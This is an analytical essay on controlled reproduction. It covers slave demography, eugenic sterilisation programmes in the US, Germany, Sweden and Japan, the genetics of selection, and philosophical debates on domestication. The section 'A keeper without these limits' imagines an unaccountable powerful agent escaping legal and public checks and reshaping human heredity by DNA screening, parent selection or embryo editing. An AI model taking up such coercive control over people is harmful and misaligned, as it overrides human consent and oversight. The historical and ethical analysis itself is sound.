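In *A Dreadful Childhood* (1986), the economic historian Richard Steckel estimated that around 350 of every 1,000 enslaved infants born alive died before their first birthday. If stillbirths are included, nearly half of all babies were lost. Early research based on plantation records had given an infant mortality rate of 153 per 1,000. Steckel used the heights of enslaved children to estimate their likely birth weights, and then the share of babies that size who would die. His *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the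 Heights of Children* puts the average birth weight at about 5.1 pounds. The result is close to the claim of a planter, Thomas Affleck, who wrote in 1851 that half of those born died within a year.

A growth rate of 2.4% a year multiplies a population by about 1.9 over a generation of 27 years. For that to happen, each woman who reaches adulthood must have an average of 3.8 children who also survive to adulthood. If half of all children die before adulthood, she must bear between seven and eight. The census recorded this growth but not how many children had died.

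In *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, Steckel concludes from plantation birth and death lists that mothers' hard field labour, disease and poor diet harmed most babies before birth. Babies also received starchy food soon after birth, often in dirty conditions. But enslaved adults were fairly tall. Steckel suggests that food was distributed very unevenly by age, which would fit owners feeding people better once they were old enough to work.

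The Black population grew more slowly after emancipation, which also counts against the argument that fast population growth proves good treatment. By that argument, the slowdown would be evidence that freedom had made people worse off. The census counted about 4.4 million Black Americans, enslaved and free, in 1860 and 8.8 million in 1900. Their annual growth rate fell from about 2.3% in the forty years before 1860 to 1.7% in the forty years after.

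### Slavery and livestock keeping

The historian Karl Jacoby argued in 1994 that people modelled slavery on the keeping of domestic animals, according to a summary in The New York Review of Books. In his account, herders controlled animals with collars, chains, whips and branding irons, castrated males, and chose which animals bred. They also took the place of the dominant animal in the herd. Once farming societies had stores of food and livestock worth fighting over, the victors in their wars applied the same methods to captives. In Mesopotamia, owners branded enslaved people and priced them in cows, pigs and chickens. Aristotle compared enslaved people to tame animals and claimed that both were better off under a master.

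The resemblance between the tools is easy to document, but it is weak evidence that one practice grew out of the other. Anyone who wants to hold a strong captive will probably think of ropes and beatings, even if they have never kept cattle. The Tupinambá of Brazil held captives as slaves although they had no herds, so keeping livestock can't have been necessary for slavery in general. Jacoby's argument is more convincing for the farming states of the ancient Near East, where owners and lawmakers dealt with both slaves and livestock as property.

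Many people object to the comparison because slaveholders degraded enslaved people partly by treating them as animals. Moyn (2024), in *Animals and Slaves*, points out that the analogy's content and political use have both changed over time. Aristotle used it to justify slavery, while Marjorie Spiegel used it in *The Dreaded Comparison* (1988) to condemn the treatment of animals. In 2005 the animal-rights group PETA displayed photographs of enslaved and lynched Black people beside pictures of livestock. Officials of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, were among those who condemned the exhibition.

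Some critics object to using people's suffering to campaign for something else, and this objection applies even if every factual parallel is correct. Comparing owners' powers over enslaved people and animals is easier to defend than comparing the people with the animals. A historian can say that the 1662 act applied the ownership rule for calves to children without implying that the children were like calves.

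### Where the cases differ

Slavery did not domesticate enslaved people. Owners never held them in isolated groups long enough to produce significant hereditary change, according to the New York Review of Books. About ten human generations passed between 1619 and 1865. Belyaev's foxes changed a great deal in that many generations, but his team chose the parents very strictly. Slave owners had no comparable control, since most enslaved people formed families without an owner choosing the partners. This evidence does not support the popular claim that slave owners bred Black Americans to be better athletes.

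Enslaved people also remained able to live without their owners. They raised most of the food on cotton plantations, including what their owners ate, so the owners were more dependent on them than the reverse. The Greek philosopher Diogenes reportedly made a similar point when Manes, a man he had enslaved, ran away, saying it would be absurd if Manes could live without Diogenes but Diogenes couldn't live without Manes.

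The law could not consistently treat enslaved people as livestock. It let owners sell them like cattle but held them responsible for crimes like anyone else. Enslaved people ran away and rebelled, and perhaps 5 to 10% learned to read and write even where owners or the law forbade it, according to Children and Youth in History's *Childhood and Transatlantic Slavery*. *Racism, African American Women, and Their Sexual and Reproductive Health* reports that some women resisted forced reproduction by ending pregnancies that resulted from rape.

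The censuses of 1850 and 1860 recorded few escapes. Running away usually meant leaving one's family behind, and patrols watched the roads, so the low numbers aren't evidence that people accepted slavery. Engerman and colleagues note that during the Civil War, plantation discipline broke down wherever the fighting came close. Before the war, owners almost never freed people voluntarily. The 1860 census recorded only 3,018 such cases among nearly four million enslaved people.

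The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the United States in 1865. Nobody could claim a child by owning the mother any longer, and many freed people spent years searching for relatives whom owners had sold. But in the twentieth century, many states passed laws that let officials control who could have children by sterilising people.

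## Eugenic sterilization and state control of human reproduction

Eugenics is the idea that a society should improve its heredity by influencing who has children. Indiana passed the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and many other American states, Germany, Sweden and Japan followed. Unlike slave owners, who had wanted the people they owned to have more children, these governments wanted fewer births among people they considered unfit.

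### From livestock to people

Francis Galton, who listed the conditions for domesticating animals, also founded eugenics. In 1865, the year he published that list, he wrote in *Hereditary Talent and Character* that people could create a "galaxy of genius" by spending a twentieth as much on improving humanity as they spent on breeding horses and cattle. His *Inquiries into Human Faculty* (1883) introduced the word "eugenics" for "the science of improving stock". His main evidence was that eminent British families produced many eminent men. According to American Heritage, he concluded that achievement was closely linked to heredity, though such families also passed on money and connections.

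The American Breeders' Association, founded in the United States in 1903, brought together farm breeders, biologists and people who hoped to improve the human race, according to the DNA Learning Center's *Eugenics, a subject for investigation rather than instruction*. It set up a eugenics committee in 1906 and later made the committee a section alongside the one for plants. The biologist Charles Davenport, who had studied inheritance in poultry, was its secretary. The first issue of the American Breeders Magazine (1910) had a line from Galton as its motto and listed committees on breeding tobacco and exporting pedigreed animals.

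Davenport hired Harry Laughlin, a Missouri agriculture teacher who had first written to him about breeding chickens, to run a eugenics research office. Laughlin wrote a model sterilisation law that Virginia's legislators drew on in 1924. According to *Kallmann Syndrome*, his work also helped inspire the sterilisation plan that German officials drafted in 1932, before the Nazis took power. But one of the Association's discussions of eugenics included a warning that research had to come before teaching and that impetuous enthusiasts were the greatest danger.

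### The United States after Buck v. Bell

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law on sterilizing patients in certain state institutions who supposedly had hereditary insanity or "imbecility". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's opinion described the procedure. The superintendent petitioned the institution's own board of directors. The patient and a guardian received notice, could attend the hearing, and could appeal to the county court and then to the state's highest court. Holmes thought these steps protected patients very carefully.

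Carrie Buck had every formal right of appeal, but nobody in court was really trying to win for her. She was eighteen, and the institution had classed her, her mother and her baby as feeble-minded. Buck said she became pregnant because a relative of her foster parents raped her. The superintendent, Albert Priddy, wanted the courts to approve the sterilization law before he used it widely, so he arranged an appeal against his own order, as Encyclopedia Virginia explains. Laughlin gave evidence about Buck's heredity in a written deposition based on facts Priddy had supplied, which The New Atlantis (2013) reproduces. The historian Paul Lombardo later showed that Buck's lawyer was a former director of the institution who hardly contested the evidence, and that her daughter went on to do well at school.

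The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against Buck, and Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." American Heritage reports that the average number of forced sterilisations then rose from 230 a year to almost 2,300. By the 1970s, when the practice had largely ended, the total was more than 60,000. Nearly half of the operations before 1940 took place in California, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum booklet *The Mentally and Physically Handicapped*.

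### Germany

The German law of 1933 applied to the whole population, not only to people in institutions. The Virginia Holocaust Museum's *Law for the Prevention of Offspring with Hereditary Diseases* (1933), a translation of the law, lists eight conditions, including "mental deficiency", schizophrenia, epilepsy, blindness and deafness, and adds severe alcoholism. People could apply for their own sterilisation, but state doctors and the heads of institutions could also apply to have people sterilised against their will. A judge and two doctors decided each case by majority vote in a closed hearing, and doctors called to give evidence could not refuse on grounds of confidentiality. The person had a month to appeal to a higher eugenics court. If the appeal failed, the law required the operation and allowed the police to use force.

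According to the University of Oregon, 388,400 people were reported to the courts under the law in 1934 and 1935. Heads of health institutions made about a third of the reports. Two-thirds of the cases reached a hearing, and the courts approved sterilization in the vast majority of them. WordDisk's *Law for the Prevention of Hereditarily Diseased Offspring*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, says that 3,559 of nearly 4,000 appeals failed in 1934.

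The US Holocaust Memorial Museum estimates that doctors sterilised 400,000 Germans under the law and that hundreds of people, mostly women, died as a result. The museum's booklet gives a range of 300,000 to 400,000. The government largely suspended the programme in 1939, the year it began murdering disabled patients.

### Sweden and Japan

Sweden was a democracy throughout its sterilisation programme. From 1935 to 1975 its law allowed doctors to sterilise some people without their consent, according to *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists*. The national medical board decided most cases on written applications, without a court hearing. Officials often got people to sign by making sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution or having an abortion. A government commission reported in 2000 that doctors had sterilised about 63,000 people, most of them women. It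 classed about 21,000 of the sterilisations as forced and another 6,000 as the result of pressure. Many of the others were women who wanted no more children, so the Swedish total isn't directly comparable with the German one.

Japan passed its law in 1948 and kept it until 1996. *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (Supreme Court of Japan, 2024) describes two procedures. A doctor could operate with the consent of the patient and spouse if either of them, or a close blood relative, had a listed condition. For hereditary mental illness and some other conditions, the doctor applied to a prefectural board, which could order the operation without consent. Patients could object to the board's decision and go to court, but many had little chance of doing so. In 1953 the health ministry told governors that doctors could use restraint, anaesthetics or deception where necessary. The ministry complained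 in 1954 and 1957 that prefectures were performing fewer operations than planned.

Doctors sterilised about 25,000 people in Japan, at least 16,500 of them without consent, according to TRT World's *Japan passes a law to compensate victims of forced sterilisations*. Recorded consent did not always come from the patient. In 1960 a deaf woman's mother took her to hospital, where doctors ended her pregnancy and sterilised her. They treated the mother's agreement as the consent of both the woman and her partner.

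### The 2024 ruling and compensation

For years the Japanese government said that the eugenic sterilizations had been legal and required no compensation. Under a 2019 law, it gave each victim 3.2 million yen but did not accept legal liability. When victims sued, the government argued that their claims had expired after 20 years.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence on 3 July 2024. It held that the sterilisation provisions had violated the constitution's guarantees of individual dignity and equality from the start, whatever people believed in 1948. The Court found them unconstitutional even when the person had consented, because asking someone to give up having children for the sake of the nation's heredity was an affront to that person's dignity. It also held that a government that had sterilised people under an unconstitutional law for 48 years could not escape liability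 just because the victims had sued late.

Parliament passed a new compensation law that October. It gives 15 million yen to each person sterilised and 5 million to a spouse, and people forced to have abortions can claim 2 million. Claims opened in January 2025 and close after five years. *旧優生保護法の補償審査* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the government had received 2,847 claims and approved 2,061 by the end of September 2026. Only 933 of those approvals were for the main payment to a sterilised person, less than 4% of the number sterilised. Many victims have died, and a lawyer for the plaintiffs told Jiji Press (*Takaichi Meets with Forced Sterilization Victims*) that others may not know about the law or may still be unable to speak out. Missing records are now less of an obstacle because reviewers may accept a credible account without them.

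### Why the genes would hardly change

Even a programme that never made a mistake would have changed the frequency of most rare genes very slowly. A *recessive* gene version causes a condition only in people who inherit two copies, one from each parent. Call its share of all copies of that gene *q*. If people choose partners without regard to the gene, the population divides as follows:

no copies: (1 − q)²  
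one copy: 2q(1 − q)  
two copies: q²

Suppose the state prevents everyone with two copies from having children. The next generation then comes only from the other two groups. Carriers, who have one copy, pass it to half their children on average, so the new share is:

q′ = q(1 − q) ÷ [(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)] = q ÷ (1 + q)

Taking the reciprocal of both sides gives 1/q′ = 1/q + 1. Each generation adds exactly one to 1/q, so the number of generations needed to reduce the share from q0 to q is:

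n = 1/q − 1/q0

Cutting a gene version's share from 1% to 0.5% therefore takes 200 − 100 = 100 generations, or about 2,700 years at 27 years per generation. Progress is slow because sterilisation misses the carriers. At a share of 1%, out of every 10,000 people, one has the condition and 198 are healthy carriers, who hold 99% of the copies.

Eugenicists had access to this arithmetic by 1917, when the geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in the *Journal of Heredity*, formerly the *American Breeders Magazine*. He found that reducing a recessive condition from 1% of people to one in 100,000 would take more than 8,000 years. The statistician Ronald Fisher, who supported eugenics, replied in 1924 that the number affected would fall by about 17% in the first generation alone. Both calculations are correct. In Punnett's example, the version of the gene that causes the condition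 initially makes up 10% of the copies of the gene, so sterilisation removes many copies at first and fewer as the condition becomes rare.

Dominant conditions, which need only one copy, could in principle disappear much faster. Huntington's disease, which was on the German list, is dominant, but its symptoms usually start in middle age, after most people have had their children.

### Conditions that were not inherited as claimed

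These calculations assume that one gene causes the condition, which was false for most of the people sterilised. Ernst Rüdin, a German psychiatrist, tested whether schizophrenia followed the simple recessive pattern. If it did, about a quarter of the children of two healthy carriers should have developed it. He found 5%, according to *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’*, but he did not change his views and later helped write the official commentary on the German law. Schizophrenia does run in families, and twin studies suggest a large genetic contribution, but thousands of variants are involved and most patients have no affected parent.

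In *Psychiatric Genocide* (2010), E. Fuller Torrey and Robert Yolken estimated that Nazi Germany sterilised or killed at least 220,000 people with schizophrenia, probably most of those in the country. The rate of new cases after the war was, if anything, unexpectedly high. Inconsistent postwar diagnosis makes this evidence less reliable, but there is no sign that the programme reduced the illness.

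"Feeble-mindedness" was an even worse target, because officials applied the label to people who were poor, badly schooled or, like Carrie Buck, pregnant outside marriage. In Japan, a 1952 amendment openly extended sterilisation to people with mental illnesses that were not hereditary. Two of the people in the 2024 case had lost their hearing through illness and had partners who were deaf from birth. Doctors sterilised these two, whose deafness their children could not have inherited, rather than their partners.

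### Selection compared with farm animals

The programmes also sterilised a small share of each population. The last column of the table shows the number sterilised divided by a rough population figure for the middle of the period.

| Country | Years | People sterilised | Per 10,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to 1970s | over 60,000 | 5 |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | 300,000 to 400,000 | 45 to 60 |
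| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | 63,000, many voluntarily | 90 |
| Japan | 1949 to 1996 | 25,000 | 2 to 3 |

Holmes admitted that Virginia's sterilization law left out "the multitudes outside" institutions, but answered that a state could start with the people it could reach. That may have been enough for a constitutional argument, but sterilizing a few people and leaving the rest alone is a very weak form of selection. Animal breeders select much more strongly by keeping only a few parents and excluding most of the population.

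Suppose a state could rank everyone perfectly on some trait and sterilise the lowest 1% before they had children. The remaining parents would average only about 0.03 standard deviations above the whole population, while the foxes that Belyaev's team chose as parents were about 1.7 standard deviations above average. The breeder's equation implies that, for an equally heritable trait, the state would need more than 60 generations to match one generation of fox breeding, and none of the four programmes lasted three human generations.

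### A keeper without these limits

A more powerful agent that controlled human reproduction for thousands of years could complete even slow selection. Germany's sterilisation law was in force for 11 years, and the other programmes ended because legislators, courts or public opinion turned against them. In Britain, Parliament rejected a sterilisation bill in 1931. An agent that didn't answer to the people it controlled would face fewer such obstacles.

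Full control over who has children would matter more than time. If a keeper could test everyone's DNA and stop even healthy carriers from having children, it would remove a recessive gene version in one generation, apart from new mutations. If that version made up 1% of all copies of the gene, this would exclude only about 2% of people. The keeper could also choose parents as strictly as Belyaev did, but people reproduce slowly. If only a fifth of women had children, each would need about ten who survived to adulthood to keep the population steady, and ten generations would take around 270 years.

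A keeper could use genome editing to change every embryo within one generation, without deciding who had children or with whom. Temperament and intelligence would be much harder to edit than a single-gene disease because, like milk yield in cattle, they depend on many genes.

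## Whether domestication wrongs the animals

Philosophers disagree about whether domestication wrongs the animals. The question is unusually hard because almost none of these animals would have existed without domestication. Most people accept that farmers castrate male calves and choose mates for cows, as long as the animals don't suffer much. By contrast, Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the forced sterilisation of people had violated the victims' dignity from the start.

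### The argument from existence

The Victorian critic Leslie Stephen thought farming was good for farm animals. In *Social Rights and Duties* (Stephen, 1896), he wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig. His argument has three premises. Farmers breed pigs only because people eat them. A farm pig gets food, shelter and a keeper with a strong motive to look after it, so its life is good, though short. A short, good life is better than no life. If all three are true, people who eat bacon benefit pigs.

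The second premise depends on how farmers treat their animals. A farmer has a motive to keep an animal healthy only as far as it pays, and a broiler that goes lame a few days before slaughter costs the farmer little. So Stephen's argument applies, at best, to animals that live well.

Henry Salt, an English campaigner for humane treatment of animals, attacked the third premise. In *The Philosopher and the Pig* (Salt, 1896), he imagined a pig replying that it had never agreed to be butchered in exchange for being given life. He developed the point in *A Metaphysic of the Larder* (Salt, 1923), arguing that only an existing animal can be called happy or unhappy. An animal that is never born therefore misses nothing, and we can't compare an existing animal's life with never having existed.

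Part of Stephen's own discussion supports Salt. A few pages before the remark about bacon, Stephen argued that a species can die out without any of its members suffering, just as "a corporation may be suppressed without injury to its members". By that reasoning, pigs would not suffer if people gave up bacon and farmers stopped breeding them.

But Salt's argument seems to prove too much. If we can't compare existence with non-existence, we also can't say it is bad for a calf to be born into constant pain. Many philosophers respond that the misery a life would contain is a reason not to create it, but the happiness is not a reason to create it, a view known as the *asymmetry*. They point out that a suffering calf exists and has something to complain about, while a happy calf that nobody bred doesn't exist to have a complaint. Critics answer that if future pain counts before conception, future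 pleasure should count too. The asymmetry matches what most people believe about having children, but nobody has found a justification for it that most philosophers accept.

Salt's other objection is that even if existence is a benefit, giving it to someone doesn't entitle you to do what you like to them afterwards. Salt recalled that in 1883 Sir Herbert Maxwell defended pigeon shooting in Parliament by saying that a pigeon would rather live and be shot at than never live. Another member, W. E. Forster, replied that the House had to consider pigeons that already existed. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1982) later imagined a couple who have a child only because a rich man will pay them for a slave. The child would not otherwise have existed and may have a life worth living, but hardly anyone thinks this excuses the couple or the buyer.

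Salt also replied that nobody raises pigs to give them a chance to live (Prindle Institute, 2022). That is true, but people can benefit others without meaning to.

### The non-identity problem

Breeders also create animals with inherited defects, and it is surprisingly hard to explain how this harms them. Derek Parfit called this kind of puzzle the *non-identity problem* in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Which individual comes into existence depends on which egg and sperm meet. If a breeder mates two flat-faced bulldogs, the puppy may struggle to breathe all its life. If the breeder had chosen a longer-muzzled father, a different puppy would have been born. The philosopher Clare Palmer examined this case in *Does Breeding a Bulldog Harm It?* (2012). The problem arises from three premises:

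1. An act harms an animal only if it leaves that animal worse off than it would otherwise have been.
2. If the breeder had chosen differently, this puppy would not have existed.
3. The puppy's life is worth living despite its poor breathing.

So the breeder has not harmed the puppy. The same reasoning applies to the hens that produce broiler chicks. Farmers keep these hens hungry, and can say that unlimited feed would make them lame. The breeding company can say that the hens would not exist without its breeding programme. If both are right, neither has made the hens worse off.

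Most people who reject this conclusion give up the first premise. Parfit suggested comparing outcomes instead of individuals. If the same number of animals will exist either way, it is worse to create the ones with worse lives. This explains why the bulldog breeder acted badly, but it doesn't make the puppy the victim. Another response is that struggling to breathe is a harm in itself, so the breeder harms the puppy even if its only alternative was not existing. But every animal suffers at some point, so anyone who holds this view must explain when a good life makes up for the harm.

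The non-identity problem covers only decisions that affect which animals exist. A farmer who dehorns a calf without pain relief harms a particular calf, which would have been better off with an anaesthetic. Genome editing may also fall outside the problem. If an edited embryo would have grown into the same pig without the edit, the edit can make that pig better or worse off.

### Adding up billions of short lives

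Parfit's comparison assumes that the number of animals stays the same, but farming changes it, so philosophers need another way to compare outcomes. On a *total view*, the best outcome has the most welfare summed across all lives, after subtracting suffering. An extra happy pig therefore makes the world better, even if being born did not benefit the pig. This gives Stephen's argument a basis that Salt's reply doesn't address.

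The simplest way to value a life is to multiply its length by its average welfare per day. By this measure, chicken farming adds an enormous amount of welfare or suffering to the world, depending on whether the days of the 74 billion chickens that people kill each year are good or bad on balance. Nobody can measure a chicken's welfare precisely enough to calculate the total, and for birds whose lives are close to neutral, a small error could change the sign.

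The total view can also count against reforms that improve animals' lives. Suppose a fast-growing broiler lives for 40 days at a welfare of −10 a day, and a slower, healthier one lives for 56 days at −8:

fast-growing bird: 40 × (−10) = −400  
slower bird: 56 × (−8) = −448

Each day is less bad for the slower-growing bird, but it lives through more of them, so its life contains more suffering. If its welfare were −7 a day, its total would be −392 and the reform would be a slight improvement. These numbers are invented, but they show that if broilers' lives are bad overall, a slower-growing breed doesn't necessarily reduce total suffering.

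When lives are good, the total view has a different problem. A thousand hens with a welfare of 10 each have a total of 10,000, while 100,000 hens with a welfare of 0.2 each have a total of 20,000. The second flock is therefore better on the total view, although its hens' lives are barely worth living. Parfit called the human version of this result the *repugnant conclusion*. Killing also matters little on this view. If a farmer painlessly kills a contented hen and replaces her with an equally contented one, the total stays the same.

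Farms also replace wild habitat, so a complete sum has to include the wild animals that would have lived there. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Meat is Moral, and Veggies are Immoral*, argues that an area of farmland supports more "higher" animals, such as pigs and cows, than the same area of wild land, though he accepts that the farm animals may have worse lives. EA Forum's *Logic of the larder* describes a related argument by the researcher Carl Shulman that switching to a vegan diet could increase suffering if most wild animals have bad lives and the diet leaves room for more of them.

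Gaverick Matheny and Kai Chan reached a different conclusion in 2005. They argued that many farm animals probably have lives not worth living, and that others displace many wild animals. They also pointed out that people who wanted more animals to exist could support far more of them with the same resources, for example by keeping mice. This is a serious difficulty for Stephen's argument, since few people who defend eating bacon think we have a duty to raise large numbers of happy mice.

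### Whether animals chose domestication

The science writer Stephen Budiansky defended domestication differently in *The Covenant of the Wild*. He argued that animals were partners in domestication, because wild animals approached people for the food and protection they gained, and their descendants became far more numerous than their wild relatives. According to Palmer's *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (1997), Budiansky thinks people break this bargain if they leave the animals with worse shelter or protection than they would have had in the wild.

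Budiansky's history fits the commensal route, on which wolves and junglefowl came to people for food, much better than it fits hunted sheep or captured foxes. Even the wolves, which could leave whenever they liked, chose only to feed near people and did not agree to let people breed their descendants into dogs such as pugs.

Palmer compares the supposed bargain with the *social contract*, the agreement by which, according to some political philosophers, people accept a government. She finds four features common to most versions of the theory: the parties move from one condition to another, they give up some freedom, they are free and equal and understand what they are agreeing to, and they all gain. Domestication has the first two features but lacks the third, because animals can't understand an agreement and have much less power than people.

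Defenders of a contract could appeal to *tacit consent*, which people supposedly give by accepting a government's benefits, or to *hypothetical consent*, which is what animals would agree to if they could understand the offer. Palmer objects that neither kind of consent means anything without an alternative. Even Thomas Hobbes, whose social contract gave the ruler almost unlimited power, let subjects resist a ruler who threatened their lives. Most domesticated animals can't withdraw from the contract, because breeding has left them unable to live in the wild.

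Broilers can't live without people, but Palmer overstates the point by applying it to domesticated animals in general. Horses, pigs and some cattle live well on their own, and the ancestors of dingoes returned to the wild. Even so, "consent" is a poor description of a stabled horse's position, because the horse can't leave.

She also asks who is supposed to gain from the contract. If invaders from space bred huge numbers of people to be fat and docile, few of us would say humanity was better off. Social contracts are meant to benefit individuals, so a larger population is not enough to show that the animals gain. Whether individual animals gain depends on how we weigh safety and regular meals against freedom, and the answer may well differ between a pet and a farmed pig.

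Budiansky could drop the idea of consent and keep his standard that domesticated animals should not be worse off than they would be in the wild. That standard would protect many animals only weakly, because so many wild animals starve or die young. It is also unclear how to apply it to a broiler chicken, which could not live in the wild. A wild junglefowl is a different animal, so comparing the broiler with one raises the non-identity problem again.

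Palmer criticizes only the idea of a contract and does not argue that domestication is wrong. According to *Palmer, Ch 3*, a set of lecture notes on her later book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), people have special obligations to domesticated animals because people caused their situation. This explains why an owner who abandons a dog does something worse than a walker who leaves a hungry fox alone, without claiming that the dog agreed to anything.

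### Letting domesticated animals die out

In *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, on his Abolitionist Approach website, the legal scholar Gary Francione argues that domestication is wrong however kindly people treat the animals. The law treats pets as property, so an owner can usually have a healthy dog killed. Francione wants to end that status, but he doesn't think this would be enough, because breeders have created animals that are submissive and depend on people for food, exercise and almost everything else. Unlike nearly all children, these animals never outgrow their dependence. Francione concludes that people should care for the domesticated animals that already exist and stop breeding more.

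He applies this even to animals with excellent homes. In *"Pets": The Inherent Problems of Domestication* (2012), he writes that he and his partner love the five rescued dogs they live with, but that if only two dogs were left in the world, the couple would not let them breed, even if every puppy were guaranteed a home as good as theirs.

It is hard to say whom that breeding would wrong. The puppies would have good lives and could not have existed otherwise. Francione responds by imagining that scientists could create people who would always depend on others and serve them as companions or do their housework. Most of us would object, even if these people were happy. The comparison shows, as Kavka's does, that creating someone for other people's purposes can seem wrong without making anyone worse off. It is less persuasive about a dog that nobody expects to work, because part of what disturbs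 us is the thought of people who could have run their own lives.

Francione also exaggerates how dependent these animals are. His description fits a broiler much better than a street dog or a free-living horse.

Letting domesticated animals die out would also require people to control their reproduction more than ever before. They would have to sterilise or separate hundreds of millions of free-living dogs, as well as every farm herd. Francione replies that animals have no right to reproduce, because if they did, a vegan world would have to let billions of cows, pigs and chickens multiply without limit. This is a good reason to limit their numbers, but it doesn't show that they should die out.

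*In Defence of Extinctionism* (Albersmeier 2014) offers a different justification for limiting reproduction, based on the vulnerability of domesticated animals and the interests of the society they share with people. The argument is strongest where the young are likely to suffer. The case for sterilising India's street dogs, most of whose pups die before they can breed, is much stronger than the case for preventing a healthy pet from having puppies that would all find good homes.

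### Domesticated animals as citizens

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka agree with Francione that people wronged animals by domesticating them, but they conclude that domesticated animals should become citizens rather than die out. They first made the case in *Zoopolis* (2011) and summarise it in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014). They argue that people brought these animals into human society as a subordinate caste, bred them to need care and closed off other ways of living. When a society has done something similar to a group of people, justice requires it to make them full members and does not require them to leave or die out. Shared membership is possible with domesticated animals because they can trust, communicate and cooperate with people.

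As citizens, animals would have the right to live in the community, to receive health care and to have their interests count when the community makes rules. They would also have duties. Owners could train a dog not to bite or jump on people, for example, because everyone who shares a society has to learn some restraint. Animals could also do work that suits them, such as grazing around solar panels.

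Kymlicka and Donaldson illustrate the difference with Bill and Lou, two oxen that ploughed fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. Lou injured his leg, and Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to slaughter them for hamburgers and turned down a sanctuary's offer to take them for free. Some animal-rights advocates thought the oxen should never have worked. Kymlicka and Donaldson think the work could have been fair, but that the oxen had earned retirement.

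Grandjean (2014), in *Political Animals?*, objects that animals are innocent in a way that makes them unfit for citizenship, since nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. Kymlicka and Donaldson reply that young children and people with severe cognitive disabilities are members of society too, and that others can learn their wishes from how they behave. This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that "citizen" is the right word for an ox. A law that guaranteed Lou veterinary care and a retirement could protect him just as well without calling him a citizen.

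The other main dispute is about dependence. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that Francione's low opinion of dependent lives would be insulting if he applied it to disabled people. Francione replies that disabled people's dependence is different, because nobody bred them to be easy to control. Societies also put a lot of effort into helping them live as independently as they wish. He is right that deliberately creating dependence needs a justification. But a dependent life can be good for the one who lives it, so dogs' need for people doesn't by itself show that there should be no more dogs.

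Francione compares domesticated animals to slaves because the law treats both as property. But he rejects Donaldson and Kymlicka's further claim that animals, like freed slaves, should become full citizens. He says a freed person is the same person without the legal status of property, while domestication changed the animals themselves. The history of American slavery supports this distinction, since owners did not domesticate the people they enslaved. But this biological change gives people more responsibility for domesticated animals, because many of these animals have nowhere else to go.

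Francione's worry about exploitation is stronger. He notes that some writers who favour including animals in politics still allow people to use the animals' eggs and milk. A keeper who profits from an animal's work is not a reliable judge of whether it enjoys working, so someone with no stake in the result would need to enforce labour rights for animals.

Bailey points out in a discussion of *Zoopolis* that Donaldson and Kymlicka, like Francione, want to abolish property in animals. They disagree with Francione mainly about what should happen next. People could stop owning dogs without deciding that dogs should cease to exist.

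### An interest in not suffering

The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane questions whether captivity harms most animals. In *Do Animals Have an Interest in Liberty?* (2009), he defines an interest as something that affects how well an individual's life goes for that individual. He argues that most adult humans have an interest in liberty for its own sake, because they can form, reconsider and pursue their own idea of a good life. He thinks most animals can't do this, so freedom matters to them only when it helps them get something else, such as pleasure or relief from suffering.

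One of Cochrane's examples is *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his pleasant life is a television programme. Most viewers think Truman is badly off even while he is happy, because other people have arranged his life and he can't choose his own. Cochrane would say that a contented dog in a good home has no similar complaint. He thinks animals can have strong claims against their keepers without having a claim to be set free.

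A reply, *Animals Do Have an Interest in Liberty*, argues that the capacity for agency is enough to give an animal an interest in liberty. On this view, an animal that acts on its own wishes has an interest in others being unable to interfere, even if it never thinks about what makes a life good. This changes the kind of freedom at issue from making life plans to not being under another's power. Whether someone can be unfree under a master who never interferes is a separate question.

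Cochrane's view would still rule out a great deal of confinement. Junglefowl bred for tameness still want to perch and dust-bathe. If a caged hen suffers because she can do neither, she has an interest in more freedom even on his account. The two sides would disagree about a hen who didn't mind the cage, including one gene-edited to suffer less, because Cochrane's argument gives no reason to release her for the sake of liberty alone.

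The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott was once far more dismissive of domesticated animals. In *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980), he called them living artifacts and said that talking about a farm chicken's natural behavior made almost as little sense as talking about a table's. The evidence on dust-bathing counts against this, because breeding has not removed the birds' own motives, and an animal can suffer whether or not people shaped its ancestors.

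Callicott later changed his mind. In a 1988 paper, he drew on the philosopher Mary Midgley's idea that people and domesticated animals have long lived in mixed communities. According to Palmer, he suggested that these relationships involve an unspoken social contract, and that treating animals like parts of a machine breaks it. On this view, factory farming is wrong, but keeping animals is not wrong in itself. The view faces the same objection about consent as Budiansky's, though Callicott could avoid it by basing the duties on the relationship instead of a contract.

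### A hen, a street dog and a dying breed

The table compares the positions by applying each to a commercial laying hen, a healthy street dog and the last few members of a breed. Some entries extend a writer's arguments to cases the writer didn't discuss.

| Position | Laying hen | Street dog | Last members of a breed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence is a gain | Farming benefits her if her life is good overall | Its birth was a gain if its life is good | Breed more if the young would live well |
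| Domestication contract | People break it if she is worse off than in the wild | Closest to the supposed original bargain | Continuing the breed counts as a success |
| Abolition | Care for her and breed no more | Care for it and prevent puppies | Let the breed die out |
| Citizenship | She has rights to care and retirement | It has rights, perhaps as a resident rather than a citizen | Don't prevent mating without a good reason |
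| Interests without liberty | People may keep her if she doesn't suffer | Leave it alone unless it needs help | Consider only the individual animals |
| Callicott's later view | A factory farm violates the relationship | People owe it more than a wolf | Depends on how people and the breed live together |

Many laying hens have broken keel bones, and none of these positions gives farmers a good excuse for that. A defender of the argument from existence could say that such a hen still has a life worth living, but that wouldn't justify breeding her if the farmer could have bred a healthier hen instead, or treating her badly once she had hatched.

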